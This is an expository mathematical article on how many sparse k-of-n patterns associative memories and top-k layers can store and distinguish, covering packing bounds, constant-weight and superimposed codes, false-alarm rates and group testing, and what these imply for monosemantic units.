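# Storage capacity of sparse k-of-n codes in associative memories, and what it predicts about top-k layers

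## Sparse codes, associative memories and top-k layers

A k-of-n code represents an item by switching on exactly k of n units. A unit is one neuron, or one coordinate of a layer in an artificial network, and the code is sparse when k is small compared with n. Since 1969, theorists have studied sparse codes largely as the contents of associative memories, which are networks that store many patterns in one set of connections and return one of them in response to a cue. Such a network can hold far more patterns than it has units, but only if some patterns share units. In the 2010s, machine-learning researchers began to build the same kind of sparsity into trained networks with the top-k layer, a hidden layer that keeps its k largest activations for each input and sets the others to zero. Researchers who try to interpret these networks would like each unit to stand for one feature, meaning one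 property of the input. The capacity results look discouraging for them because the stored patterns share units, but it is less obvious that features in a trained layer must do so too.

### Recall from a cue

In an ordinary computer memory, each location holds one message, and retrieving it requires the exact address. Willshaw (1971), in *Models of Distributed Associative Memory*, called this a local store. He defined a distributed store as one in which a location can contribute to several messages. The locations of a network are its connections, or synapses in a brain, so "distributed" here refers to shared connections, which is not quite the same as shared units. He also wanted his stores to be associative, meaning that they store a message together with a cue and can later retrieve the message from the cue alone, preferably even when the cue is slightly wrong or part of the store is lost.

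In heteroassociation, the memory retrieves a pattern different from the cue, such as a face from a name. In autoassociation, the cue is a fragment or damaged copy of the stored pattern, and the memory restores the full pattern.

Knoblauch and Sommer (2016), in *Structural Plasticity, Effectual Connectivity, and Memory in Cortex*, illustrate a heteroassociative network with seven input units and eight output units. Storing a pair of patterns switches on the connection from every active input unit to every active output unit. At recall, each output unit counts its switched-on connections from the active units of the cue and turns on if the count reaches a threshold, which is two in their example. In this example, a noisy version of the first input pattern retrieves the first output pattern without error. The same rules give autoassociation when the input and output units are one population.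 The network can then feed its output back in as a new cue to improve on its first answer.

An autoassociative memory, when it works, finds the cue's nearest neighbour, which is the stored pattern that has the largest overlap with the cue. Overlap is the number of active units that two patterns share. Gritsenko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2017) note in *Neural Distributed Autoassociative Memories* that this holds only while the memory is not too full. An overloaded memory may return the wrong pattern, or one that was never stored. They also note that analysts usually assume independent random patterns to simplify the mathematics, although this is probably unrealistic in applications. A trained network's features are hardly independent random draws either.

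### Local, sparse and dense codes

Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, orders codes by their activity ratio, the fraction of units active at once. Local codes have the lowest ratio, with only one active unit (k = 1), like a computer keyboard on which each key stands for one character (ignoring Shift and Control). Dense codes have the highest, with about half the units active, as in ASCII, the binary code that computers use for characters. Ratios above a half have no advantage, because swapping active and inactive units brings the ratio back below a half without losing information (Foldiak and Endres, 2008, *Sparse coding*).

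The number of k-of-n patterns is the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{k}$. For six units, numbered 1 to 6, k = 1 gives six patterns. k = 2 gives fifteen, written here as pairs of active units: 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 23, 24, 25, 26, 34, 35, 36, 45, 46 and 56. k = 3, the dense end, gives twenty, the most for any k.

Földiák compares the trade-offs of local, dense and sparse codes. A local code is easy to learn from and can represent any number of its items at once, but it has only as many items as units. A dense code has an enormous number of possible patterns, but it can represent only one at a time, and an associative memory can store relatively few of them. A sparse code has fewer possible patterns than a dense code, but most of the dense code's patterns would go unused anyway, and an associative memory can store far more sparse patterns than dense ones.

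Setting k = 1 is the simplest way to get a local code, but not the only one. Foldiak and Endres call a code local when each neuron helps represent at most one item, however many neurons each item uses. With k = 2, for example, three items represented by neurons 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6 form a local code. Adding a fourth item represented by neurons 1 and 3 makes the code non-local, because those neurons then each represent two items.

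### Four meanings of capacity

Writers on these subjects use "capacity" for at least four different quantities. The example of six units with k = 3 is enough to distinguish them.

The largest is the number of patterns that exist, which is twenty.

Fewer patterns are usable if a reader must still tell them apart when some units fail. Suppose each pattern has three of six units active, and any two patterns share at most one unit. Then a set can contain at most four patterns, such as 123, 145, 246 and 356. If one unit drops out of a pattern, the remaining two still identify it. For example, units 1 and 2 occur together only in 123.

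The number of patterns that a memory can store and recall is smaller still. Suppose an autoassociative memory stores each of the four patterns by switching on the connection between every two units in the pattern. Twelve of the fifteen possible connections are then on. If units 1 and 2 are the cue, unit 3 correctly receives two inputs, but unit 4 does too, because 145 switched on its connection with unit 1 and 246 switched on its connection with unit 2. The result is a tie between 123 and 124, although 124 was never stored. Every other two-unit fragment of a stored pattern also produces a tie. With only two of the four patterns stored, there are no ties, but storing a third brings ties back. The connections limit storage here, even though the four patterns are all distinct. *Event Recognition via Deep Hierarchical Sparse Distributed Codes*, the paper that introduced the *Sparsey* (2016) model,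 also attributes the limit to the fraction of connections already switched on, since the space of possible codes is exponentially large.

This third number, the pattern capacity, depends on how much error one accepts. Graham and Willshaw, in *Capacity and Information Efficiency of a Brain-like Associative Net*, count the pattern pairs that a net can store before one bit of a recalled pattern is wrong. To compare memories of different sizes, theorists also use information capacity, the amount of information a memory can give back, measured in bits per connection.

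The last meaning is the number of features that can be read while s of them are present at once. Each of the four patterns now stands for a feature, and the active units are all those that belong to any feature present. If 123 and 145 are both present, units 1 to 5 are on. No other pattern on the list fits inside that set, so a reader can tell which two features are there. If three features are present, all six units are on, so the fourth feature seems to be present as well. Földiák calls such features "ghost" items. With six features of one unit each, a reader can recover any combination. A code that does well against damage can therefore do badly when several features are present at once.

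The confusion persists. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tabulate seven quantities used in current discussions of neural network capacity, from the ratio of features to dimensions to the number of functions that a layer of given width can compute. They warn that seemingly conflicting bounds often hold for different input distributions, permitted errors or ways of reading the layer.

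### Top-k layers and readable units

In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) tested the effect of sparsity by itself by building a top-k layer into an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. On the image datasets MNIST and NORB, their features gave better classification than several established methods, including networks trained with dropout, which switches off units at random during training.

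The same design now serves as a tool for taking other networks apart. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), a study of a language model's internal representations, writes it as

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here x is the input vector, z is the hidden layer of n units, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the two weight matrices W and the offset b to make x̂ close to x. Suppose n = 6 and k = 2, and the six values before selection are 0.2, 1.5, 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4. The layer keeps 1.5 and 0.9 and sets the rest to zero. Its active units form the 2-of-6 pattern 24, but they keep their values, whereas a binary pattern shows only which units are on.

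Associative memories use this operation too. In Graham and Willshaw's winners-take-all recall, the net turns on the required number of output units, choosing those with the highest sums. Knoblauch and Sommer describe the same rule as a common way to avoid setting thresholds by hand. This resemblance is one reason to expect the older theory to be relevant to top-k layers. But an associative memory has to store the patterns it is given, whereas training determines which units in a top-k layer turn on for each input.

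A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things when an experimenter changes its value. An engineer can interpret such a neuron directly. Many neurons are not like this, and the usually suspected cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping codes, or directions that are not at right angles to one another.

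Polysemantic units do not prove superposition, however. Shi and colleagues take two features, each with its own unit, and rotate the code by 45 degrees. Both units now respond to both features, but the two feature directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. Such a rotation would not affect the computation in some parts of a network, but it would in a top-k layer, which selects by comparing individual coordinates. It therefore makes sense to ask about individual units in a top-k layer.

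Researchers are still asking whether individual units represent single features. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) scores a neuron by the share of its expected squared activation that comes from the one cluster of inputs in which it specialises, so a neuron active only for that cluster scores 1. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) applies a different score to the units of top-k autoencoders trained on image models. Barez and colleagues list sparsity among the ways to design a readable network, because it limits how many units can jointly support any single feature. A budget of k active units does set that limit, but it doesn't restrict how many features a single unit can support.

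### Budget, code weight and unit load

The letter k can mean two quantities that may differ in a trained layer. One is the number of units active in the whole layer for one input, which is how k is used here. The other is the number of units that represent one feature, written here as w, for code weight. A layer with k = 32 might represent 32 features with one unit each, eight features with four units each, or a single feature with all 32 units. Counting active units does not distinguish these cases. The distinction rarely arises in the memory literature, because the item is the whole pattern and so k and w are equal. Földiák noted that the two can differ in vision, where a busy scene may have a distributed representation while the features of its objects have local ones.

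The unit load, which Graham and Willshaw call "unit usage", is the number of stored patterns in which a unit is active. If a memory of n units stores M patterns with k active units each, the patterns contain Mk activations in total, so the mean load is Mk/n. Likewise, the mean load for m features of code weight w is mw/n.

Graham and Willshaw's net has 6,144 output units, of which 180 are active in each pattern. By their calculation, it can store 5,122 pairs when it is fully connected and the cues are clean. The mean load of an output unit is then 5,122 × 180 / 6,144, or about 150 patterns, even though the net stores fewer patterns than it has output units. Units with different loads receive systematically different sums, which makes recall harder when the cue is noisy. With 40% noise, correcting the sums for each unit's load and input activity gave three to nearly four times the capacity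 of the plain rule over most levels of connectivity. The load can be even more uneven in trained layers, since some units may hardly take part. In the top-k autoencoders of *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, widening the layer lowered the fraction of units in use, so an average over all n units understates the load on the units in use.

Load over patterns and load over features can also differ widely in the same layer. If there are again six units, each standing for one feature, and any three features can occur together, the layer can show all twenty 3-of-6 patterns. Each unit is active in ten of them but stands for only one feature, so every unit is monosemantic.

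The classical results, from the associative net that Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins described in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (1969) to Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, are about patterns. One could extend them to top-k layers by arguing that sparse codes have room for many more items than units, that a layer limited to k active units during training will use that room, and that each unit will therefore end up with many features. Does the high capacity of k-of-n codes imply this, or does it imply only a high load over patterns?

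## How many k-of-n patterns can be kept apart

A layer of 1,000 units with 10 active can show $\binom{1000}{10}$ different patterns, or about 2.6 × 10²³. In *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, Ahmad and Hawkins (2015) calculate that 2,048 units with 40 active, a typical size in their model of the neocortex, can show 2.37 × 10⁸⁴ patterns, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

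These counts overstate how many patterns a memory could use, because every pattern has many near-duplicates. In a 10-of-1000 code, swapping one of a pattern's ten active units for one of the 990 inactive ones can produce 10 × 990 = 9,900 different patterns, each sharing nine active units with the original. If one active unit fails, the remaining nine fit 991 different patterns, and there is no way to tell from them which pattern was the original.

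A more useful count is the size of the largest set of patterns in which no two share more than t active units. Any t + 1 active units of a pattern then identify it, since no other pattern in the set contains all of them. Coding theorists call a set of k-of-n patterns a constant-weight code, and they usually measure separation by Hamming distance, the number of units whose state differs between two patterns. Two patterns that share b active units differ in 2(k − b) units, so overlap and Hamming distance determine each other.

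### The packing bound

Suppose first that patterns may not share any units (t = 0). Each pattern then needs k units of its own, so the maximum number of patterns is exactly n/k, rounded down to a whole number, or 100 in the example. *Improved Linear Programming Bounds on Sizes of Constant-Weight Codes* (2011) lists this among the elementary facts of the subject.

If M patterns each activate k of n units, at least two patterns must share a unit once M exceeds n/k, because the total number of activations, Mk, is then greater than n. The same holds for features if k is replaced by the code weight w, the number of units that code each feature. Some of the m features must share units once m exceeds n/w. When w = 1, sharing is unavoidable only if there are more features than units.

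For larger t, the argument counts small groups of units instead of single units. A pattern with k active units contains $\binom{k}{t+1}$ groups of t + 1 units. No group can lie in two patterns, because those patterns would then share more than t units. All the groups in all M patterns are therefore different, and the layer has only $\binom{n}{t+1}$ groups to offer. Hence

$$M \le \binom{n}{t+1} \Big/ \binom{k}{t+1}.$$

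This is the packing bound, which Liu and Shangguan (2024), in *Approximate generalized Steiner systems and near-optimal constant weight codes*, obtain by the same double counting. For n = 1000 and k = 10 it gives:

| Units that two patterns may share (t) | Largest possible M | Mean unit load at that M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 11,100 | 111 |
| 2 | 1,384,725 | 13,847 |

Allowing any two patterns to share one unit raises the limit 111-fold. The mean load, Mk/n, rises by the same factor because only M has changed. For a given M, the mean load doesn't depend on how much the patterns overlap, so a set of 11,100 patterns has a mean load of 111 whether its members overlap in one unit or in nine.

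However, limiting overlap also limits how many patterns any one unit can belong to. With t = 1, two patterns that contain the same unit can't share any others. Each needs nine of the remaining 999 units, so at most 999/9 = 111 patterns can contain that unit. Without a limit on overlap, a single unit could belong to all 11,100 patterns.

Johnson's bound, also in *Improved Linear Programming Bounds on Sizes of Constant-Weight Codes*, applies this reasoning repeatedly and rounds down at every step. For t = 2, any two units can occur together in at most 998/8 patterns, which rounds down to 124. One unit can then occur in at most 999 × 124 / 9 = 13,764 patterns, and the whole set can have at most 1,376,400. This is slightly below the figure in the table, so no code with these numbers can reach the simple bound at t = 2.

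The limits also grow much more slowly than the total number of possible patterns. With ten active units, doubling n from 1,000 to 2,000 multiplies that number by about a thousand but the bound for t = 1 by only four. Löwe and Vermet (2026), in *On associative neural networks for sparse patterns with large capacities*, consider patterns with about log n active units. The number of such patterns grows faster than any fixed power of n, while the packing bound for a fixed t is at most n to the power t + 1.

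### A code that meets the bound exactly

The bound would be of little interest if real codes always fell far short of it. One that reaches it is small enough to work out by hand. Arrange 49 units in a 7 × 7 grid and give each a column x and a row y, both numbered from 0 to 6. Arithmetic is modulo 7, so that 6 + 1 = 0. For each choice of a and b from 0 to 6, make a pattern of the seven units that satisfy

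$$y = ax + b \pmod 7.$$

This gives 49 patterns, and the seven columns of the grid bring the total to 56. These patterns are the lines of what mathematicians call the affine plane of order 7.

With a = 2 and b = 1, for example, the active units are (0,1), (1,3), (2,5), (3,0), (4,2), (5,4) and (6,6). With a = 3 and b = 0, they are (0,0), (1,3), (2,6), (3,2), (4,5), (5,1) and (6,4). The two patterns share only (1,3). Any two lines with different slopes a meet exactly once, because 7 is prime and the equation for x has a single solution. Different lines with the same slope never meet. A column meets every sloping line once and no other column.

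No two patterns therefore share more than one unit, and the packing bound for t = 1 is $\binom{49}{2}/\binom{7}{2}$ = 1176/21 = 56. The code meets this bound because every pair of units occurs together in exactly one pattern. Each unit belongs to eight patterns, one for each of the seven slopes and one for its column. If patterns could not share any units, only seven would fit. The 56 patterns are still a tiny fraction of the 85,900,584 possible 7-of-49 patterns.

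Codes as perfect as this are common when n is large enough. Liu and Shangguan recount the history. Erdős and Hanani conjectured in 1963 that, for fixed k and t, the ratio of the largest code's size to the packing bound approaches 1 as n grows. Rödl proved it in 1985. His method, the "nibble", builds the code in many small random steps. *Graph and hypergraph colouring via nibble methods* (2021) describes each step as adding a few compatible patterns and removing the groups of units they use up, which leaves a smaller, similar problem. In 2014 Keevash proved that some codes meet the bound exactly for all sufficiently large n that satisfy certain divisibility conditions. The values n = 1000, k = 10 and t = 1 satisfy those conditions, but the theorem does not establish whether 1,000 is large enough.

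For small codes that allow more overlap, the largest known code can be much smaller than the best proven upper bound. *New lower bounds for binary constant-weight codes from prescribed-automorphism search* (Dzoba, 2026) reports a record 11,388 patterns with 9 of 28 units active and at most six shared between any two, against an upper bound of 31,195. The search covered only codes with a large amount of built-in symmetry. For 6-of-18 patterns that share at most three active units, *Automated Discovery of Improved Constant Weight Binary Codes* (Rosin, 2026) reports an increase in the record from 132 to 133, against a packing bound of 204. The new code came from one of two search methods that succeeded out of 4,000 proposed by a language model. In cases like these, it is unclear how much of the gap is due to weak codes and how much to loose bounds.

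### Patterns drawn at random

Theorists of associative memory usually store random patterns, without trying to keep them apart. The overlap of two random k-of-n patterns follows the hypergeometric distribution. Given one pattern, the other must take b of its active units from the k that are already on and the remaining k − b from the n − k that are off. The chance of an overlap of exactly b is therefore

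$$P(b) = \binom{k}{b}\binom{n-k}{k-b} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The mean overlap is k²/n, because each of the k units in one pattern has a k/n chance of being on in the other. For n = 1000 and k = 10, the mean is 0.1. About 90.4% of pairs share no units, 9.2% share one, 0.38% share two and 0.008% share three.

Small percentages matter here because M patterns form M(M − 1)/2 pairs. Just 23 random patterns form 253 pairs, of which about one is expected to share two or more units. In a set of 11,100 random patterns, each pattern would share at least two units with about 43 others, whereas no two patterns in the ideal code of that size share more than one. The load would also vary between units, with a mean of 111 and a standard deviation of about 10, while every unit in the ideal code has a load of exactly 111.

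A simple remedy is to draw patterns one at a time and reject any that shares more than t units with an earlier choice. Each accepted pattern rules out the same fraction of all possible patterns. For t = 1 this fraction is about one in 257, so the process accepts at least 258 patterns before it runs out of candidates. The same argument gives the general lower bound that Levenshtein published in 1971. *Exponential decay of intersection volume* (2021) states this bound as the total number of patterns divided by the number that share more than t units with any given one.

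| Units that two patterns may share (t) | Random draws before about one pair breaks the limit | Guaranteed with rejection | Packing bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 11 | 100 |
| 1 | 23 | 258 | 11,100 |
| 2 | 155 | about 12,000 | 1,384,725 |

The guarantee is pessimistic because it assumes that no candidate is ever ruled out twice. Many candidates clash with several accepted patterns at once, so the process goes on for longer. Its length is best understood for k = 3 and t = 1. *Random greedy triangle-packing beyond the 7/4 barrier* (2011) cites proofs from the 1990s that random choice with rejection leaves unused a share of the pairs of units that shrinks to zero as n grows, so the code comes close to the packing bound. For larger patterns, *Advancing the Rödl Nibble* (2025) mentions a folklore conjecture that the same process produces codes as large as the best that the paper's more elaborate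 method can guarantee.

Random patterns do much better if the limit on overlap is a fraction of k instead of one or two units. If two 10-of-1000 patterns count as too similar only when they share more than five units, we can draw about 250,000 patterns, without rejecting any, before we expect one pair to exceed the limit. This is still far below the packing bound for t = 5, which is about 6.5 trillion, but it already gives a mean load of 2,500 patterns per unit.

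Patterns with more active units are much easier to keep apart by this standard. Ahmad and Hawkins calculate the chance that two random patterns on 1,024 units share at least half their active units. With four active units, the chance is one in 14,587. With 20, it is less than one in 10¹³ because the patterns must share ten units instead of two, even though the mean overlap rises from 0.016 to 0.39 units.

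### Codes with one active unit per block

Some constructions fall between random patterns and perfect codes and can be written down directly. A common one divides the layer into k blocks and switches on one unit in each. Gripon and Berrou (2011), in *Sparse neural networks with large learning diversity*, built an associative memory on this code with blocks of equal size. *A Massively Parallel Associative Memory Based on Sparse Neural Networks* (Yao, Gripon and Rabbat, 2013) gives an example with four blocks of 16 units. Each message has four symbols with 16 possible values each, and the message (9, 4, 3, 10) switches on unit 9 of the first block, unit 4 of the second, and so on. This gives 16⁴ = 65,536 patterns, about a tenth of the 635,376 possible 4-of-64 patterns.

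The blocks make patterns easy to read, since a reader only has to find the most active unit in each block, but they do not keep the patterns apart. Two messages that differ in one symbol still share k − 1 active units. The blocks also do not reduce the overlap between random messages. With ten blocks of 100 units, two random messages agree in any one block with probability 1/100, so they share 0.1 active units on average, the same as for unrestricted patterns. Gripon and Berrou describe the code within each block as weak and rely on the connections that their memory stores between active units to keep messages apart. Two messages that differ in one symbol differ in 2(k − 1) of these connections, or six when there are four blocks.

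To keep the patterns themselves apart, one has to use only a subset of the block code. One way is to use the affine plane with its seven columns as blocks, since each of the 49 non-vertical lines has exactly one unit in each block. The same construction works for ten blocks of 97 units, because 97 is prime. It gives 97² = 9,409 patterns, any two of which share at most one unit. This is 85% of the packing bound for 1,000 units, although the patterns use only 970. Adding an x² term to the equation for the lines gives 97³ = 912,673 patterns, any two of which share at most two units. This is about two-thirds of Johnson's bound.

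Baum, Moody and Wilczek proposed another selection in 1988, which Hobson and Austin (2011), in *Improved Storage Capacity in Correlation Matrix Memories Storing Fixed Weight Codes*, explain with ten units in sections of 5, 3 and 2. The section lengths must have no common factors. The first pattern switches on the first unit of every section, and each later pattern moves one place along in every section, returning to the start when a section ends. Numbering the units 1 to 10 across the sections, the patterns begin

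- 1, 6, 9
- 2, 7, 10
- 3, 8, 9
- 4, 6, 10
- 5, 7, 9
- 1, 8, 10
- 2, 6, 9

and they repeat only after 5 × 3 × 2 = 30. Two patterns share a unit in a section when the number of steps between them is a multiple of that section's length. To share units in two sections, they must be a multiple of both lengths apart. The first six patterns (2 × 3, the product of the two shortest lengths) therefore share at most one unit with each other. The seventh shares units 6 and 9 with the first.

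The method gives six 3-of-10 patterns here, while the largest set in which any two patterns share at most one unit has 13. It does better at larger sizes. With sections of 89, 91, 95, 97, 99, 101, 103, 106, 107 and 109 units, 997 in total, it gives 89 × 91 = 8,099 patterns, any two of which share at most one unit. Because the sections differ in length, some units are used slightly more than others. Each unit belongs to about 74 patterns in the longest section and 91 in the shortest.

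Hobson and Austin tested these codes in a binary associative memory of the kind Willshaw and his colleagues introduced. They compared winners-take-all recall, which picks the k highest sums across the whole output, with a rule that picks the highest sum in each section. Suppose units 1 to 5 form one section, with sums 1, 3, 4, 0, 2, and units 6 to 8 form another, with sums 1, 0, 2. Winners-take-all recall picks units 2 and 3, which can't both be active because a pattern in this code has only one active unit per section. Picking the highest sum in each section gives units 3 and 8.

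Hobson and Austin simulated a memory with 256 input and 256 output units, four of them active on each side. It held 719 pairs before more than 10% of recalled patterns contained an error when recall selected the four output units with the highest sums, and 831 when it selected the highest in each section. Across their simulations, the gain was typically about 15%. Both rules used the same stored codes, so the gain comes from using the fact that each section has exactly one active unit. Hobson and Austin did not test the same memories with unrestricted random patterns, so the experiment does not measure how much the low overlap of the codes contributed.

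## How many patterns can be read when several are active at once

The packing bounds concern patterns that appear one at a time, but a hidden layer usually has to represent several features of the same input. If each of m features has a code of w units and s features are present, the active units are the union (OR) of the s codes. The simplest way to read the layer is to report each feature as present if all w of its units are on. This test never misses a feature that is present, so its only errors are false alarms, which Földiák calls "ghost" items.

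Document retrieval raised the same problem decades ago. *Nonrandom Binary Superimposed Codes* (Kautz and Singleton, 1964) describes files of edge-notched cards, one for each document. Each subject term was coded as a set of notch positions, typically three or four chosen at random, and a card carried the notches for all its document's terms. To search for a term, a user rested the stack on bars that rose under that term's positions. The bars lifted every card except those notched at all of these positions. Sometimes a card stayed down only because its other terms happened to supply the right notches, an error called a false drop. The earliest reference on such codes in the Error Correction Zoo, an online catalogue, is a 1948 thesis by Calvin Mooers.

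### False alarms with random codes

Let every code be a random choice of w of the n units. A given unit lies outside one code with probability 1 − w/n, and outside all s codes with probability (1 − w/n)^s. The average fraction of units that are on is therefore

$$q = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{w}{n}\right)^s.$$

An absent feature causes a false alarm if all w of its units are on. Each is on with probability q, so the false-alarm rate is about $q^w$.

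For n = 1000 and w = 10, ten features switch on 9.6% of the units, and the rate is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. The formula overstates the rate a little because it treats a feature's units as independent, and the exact figure is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. With 70 features present, half the units are on and the rate is about 10⁻³.

These rates apply to each absent feature separately, so the number of ghosts also grows with m. If the layer codes 10,000 features, ten present features produce about one ghost per two million inputs, while 70 produce about eleven ghosts per input.

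Ahmad and Hawkins use the same formula to show how strongly the false-alarm rate depends on the code weight w. With 20 patterns active on 1,024 units, the rate is one in 680 for w = 2 and one in 5.5 billion for w = 20. They also consider a more tolerant test that accepts a feature even when a few of its units are missing. In the example with ten features and w = 10, accepting nine of the ten units raises the rate about a hundredfold, to 6 × 10⁻⁹, and accepting eight raises it to about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

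### The best number of units per feature

A larger w means that more units must be on by chance for a false alarm, but it also means that more units are on. To find the best compromise, let p be the fraction of units that are off. When w is small compared with n, p is close to $e^{-sw/n}$, so w = −(n/s) ln p. The logarithm of the false-alarm rate is then

$$w \ln(1-p) = -\frac{n}{s}\,\ln p\,\ln(1-p).$$

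Swapping p and 1 − p leaves this expression unchanged, and it is lowest when p = 1/2. The best code weight is therefore

$$w = \frac{n}{s}\ln 2,$$

which puts half the units on and gives a false-alarm rate of 2⁻ʷ. The same optimum holds for a Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970 that records a set of items by switching on several bits for each item in a shared array.

By this rule, ten units per feature is almost ideal when 70 features are active at once (s = 70) in a layer of 1,000 units. For s = 10, the ideal is 69 units per feature, which lowers the false-alarm rate from 6 × 10⁻¹¹ with ten units to about 10⁻²¹.

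The formula also gives the number of units a layer needs. If we want at most δ ghosts per input on average, then m × 2⁻ʷ must be at most δ, and so

$$n \approx \frac{s \ln(m/\delta)}{(\ln 2)^2} \approx 2.08\, s \ln(m/\delta).$$

With 10,000 features, ten of them present at once, and one absent feature read as present per hundred inputs, the code requires 288 units, with 20 units per feature. Each unit is then shared by about 690 features on average.

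*Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) gives the same optimum for a problem that began in medicine. In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood samples from many soldiers and testing the mixture for syphilis, since one negative result clears everyone in the pool. Soldiers correspond to features, infected soldiers to features present, and pooled tests to units. A test is positive if anyone in its pool is infected, just as a unit is on if any of its features is present. Under the all-units-on rule, a soldier is declared infected if all his tests are positive. When m is large, this rule needs about s ln m / (ln 2)² tests, half of which are positive.

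The rule ignores the fact that every active unit must belong to some feature that is present. A reader that fully uses this fact needs only about s log₂(m/s) units, if s is below roughly m^0.41. No reader can do much better, because n binary units can distinguish at most 2ⁿ combinations. For example, distinguishing all the ways to choose ten of 10,000 features takes at least 112 units.

### What a budget of k active units changes

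A top-k layer with k far below n/2 cannot have half its units on, so it cannot reach this optimum. If the codes overlap little, s features switch on nearly sw units, and they fit within the budget only if sw is roughly at most k. The code weight can then be at most about k/s. When the features fill the budget exactly, a fraction k/n of the units is on, and the false-alarm rate is about

$$\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{k/s}.$$

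The table shows the result for random codes in a layer with n = 1000 and k = 32 that represents 10,000 features.

| Features present (s) | Units per feature (w) | False-alarm rate | Ghosts per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 0.03 | 314 |
| 16 | 2 | 10⁻³ | 10 |
| 8 | 4 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 |
| 4 | 8 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ |

Doubling the number of features present halves the units available to each and sharply increases the error. Eight features can be read correctly on almost every input, but with sixteen, about ten absent features also appear to be present. The error in the first row is so large because 10,000 features share 1,000 units, so a single active unit could indicate any of about ten features. With only 1,000 features, each could have its own unit, and the layer could represent any 32 of them without error.

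Group testing has a similar constraint when a sample can be divided into only so many parts. Gandikota, Grigorescu and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly Optimal Sparse Group Testing*, prove that if each feature may use at most w units, a layer needs at least about

$$n \approx w\,s\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)^{1/w}$$

units, ignoring a small correction for the permitted error. For the all-units-on test, *Near optimal sparsity-constrained group testing* (2020) quotes a sufficient number from the same work: $e\,ws(m/\xi)^{1/w}$ units, with suitable random codes, keep the chance of any error below ξ. Both results are for w growing more slowly than ln m. The number of units then depends on a power of m, whereas without the cap it grows only with ln m. For w = 3, a thousandfold increase in the number of features requires about ten times as many units. Without a cap on w, the same increase requires only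 about 14 additional units for each feature present, or 144 when s = 10.

If the union is larger than k, the layer has to cut some of the units that should be on. With eight units per feature and eight features present, the union in the same layer has about 62 units, and the layer keeps 32. If all the features are equally strong, the cut falls on units at random. A given feature then has about a 0.3% chance of keeping all eight of its units, so the all-units-on test misses almost every feature present. If the reader instead accepts any feature with at least four of its eight units on, it finds 68% of the features present and reports about 0.6 absent features per input. With a threshold of three, it finds 89% but reports 15 absent features per input.

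If the features differ clearly in strength, the four strongest can keep all their units, and the other four disappear. Having too few features to fill the budget is less serious. The layer may then keep some units that belong to no feature present, but it still has at most k units on, so the false-alarm rate stays at or below about (k/n)ʷ.

### Guarantees for every combination

These error rates are averages over random codes and random sets of features. Kautz and Singleton objected that any particular random code is likely to have a few bad combinations, and that the averages assume equally common, uncorrelated subject terms, which real document collections do not have. They therefore looked for codes that rule out errors for every combination of up to s features, and called them superimposed codes.

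They distinguished two guarantees, now called disjunct and separable. A set of codes is s-disjunct if no union of up to s codes contains the code of any other feature, so the all-units-on test never gives a false alarm. Writing the codes as columns of zeros and ones, with a row for each unit, gives a disjunct matrix. A set of codes is separable if different combinations of up to s features always produce different unions. The reader can then identify the features, but may have to search through combinations to do so. For example, suppose three features have the codes 12, 34 and 23 on four units. Every combination of at most two features has its own union, so the codes are separable for s = 2. But 12 and 34 together switch on all four units, so 23 also passes the all-units-on test.

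A limit on overlap is enough to make codes disjunct. If any two codes share at most t units, then s features can cover at most st units of another code, and they cannot cover all of it if

$$w > st.$$

In the 7 × 7 grid code, w = 7 and t = 1, so any six of its 56 features can be present without producing a ghost. Seven can produce one, because the seven columns together switch on the whole grid. The code with ten blocks of 97 units uses a construction by Kautz and Singleton. It has 9,409 patterns and t = 1, so any nine features can be present without a ghost. Its larger version has 912,673 patterns and t = 2, which lowers the limit to four.

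Kautz and Singleton also proved that the guarantee requires a minimum code weight. Suppose a feature has at most s units, and each of them also belongs to some other feature. Then at most s other features can cover it, and the code is not s-disjunct. Every feature with w ≤ s must therefore have at least one unit that no other feature uses. If every feature has such a unit, there can be no more features than units. So when there are more features than units, the all-units-on test can be guaranteed only if some features have w of at least s + 1. If all features have the same code weight, combining this with the budget gives s(s + 1) ≤ k, apart from a small allowance for overlap. With k = 32, the guarantee could then hold for about five features at a time.

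Even with no budget, the guarantee requires many units. *Sparse Combinatorial Group Testing* (2017) notes that once s is of the order of √m, no code does better than giving each feature its own unit. Aldridge and colleagues cite a bound by Shangguan and Ge which implies that an s-disjunct code with more features than units needs at least about 0.864(s + 1)² units. With 1,000 units, a guarantee for sets of 34 features is therefore impossible unless m is at most 1,000. Random sets of 34 are far easier to read. If 10,000 features have random codes of 20 units each, 34 present features produce a ghost on fewer than 1% of inputs.

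How fast n must grow with both s and m took longer to establish. Füredi (1996), in *On r-Cover-free Families*, gives a one-page proof that extends the argument about unshared units to groups of t units. At most $\binom{n}{t}$ features can have either fewer than t units or a group of t units that no other feature contains. For any remaining feature, some other feature covers any t of its units we choose. It must therefore keep more than t(s − i) units outside any i other features, or s − i more features could finish covering it. If there were s + 1 such features, the first would need more than ts units, the second more than t(s − 1) additional ones, and so on, for a total of more than ts(s + 1)/2. Choosing t to be about 2n/s² makes this total exceed n, so at most s such features can exist. It follows that m is at most about $\binom{n}{t}$, and hence

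$$n \gtrsim \frac{s^2 \log m}{4 \log s}.$$

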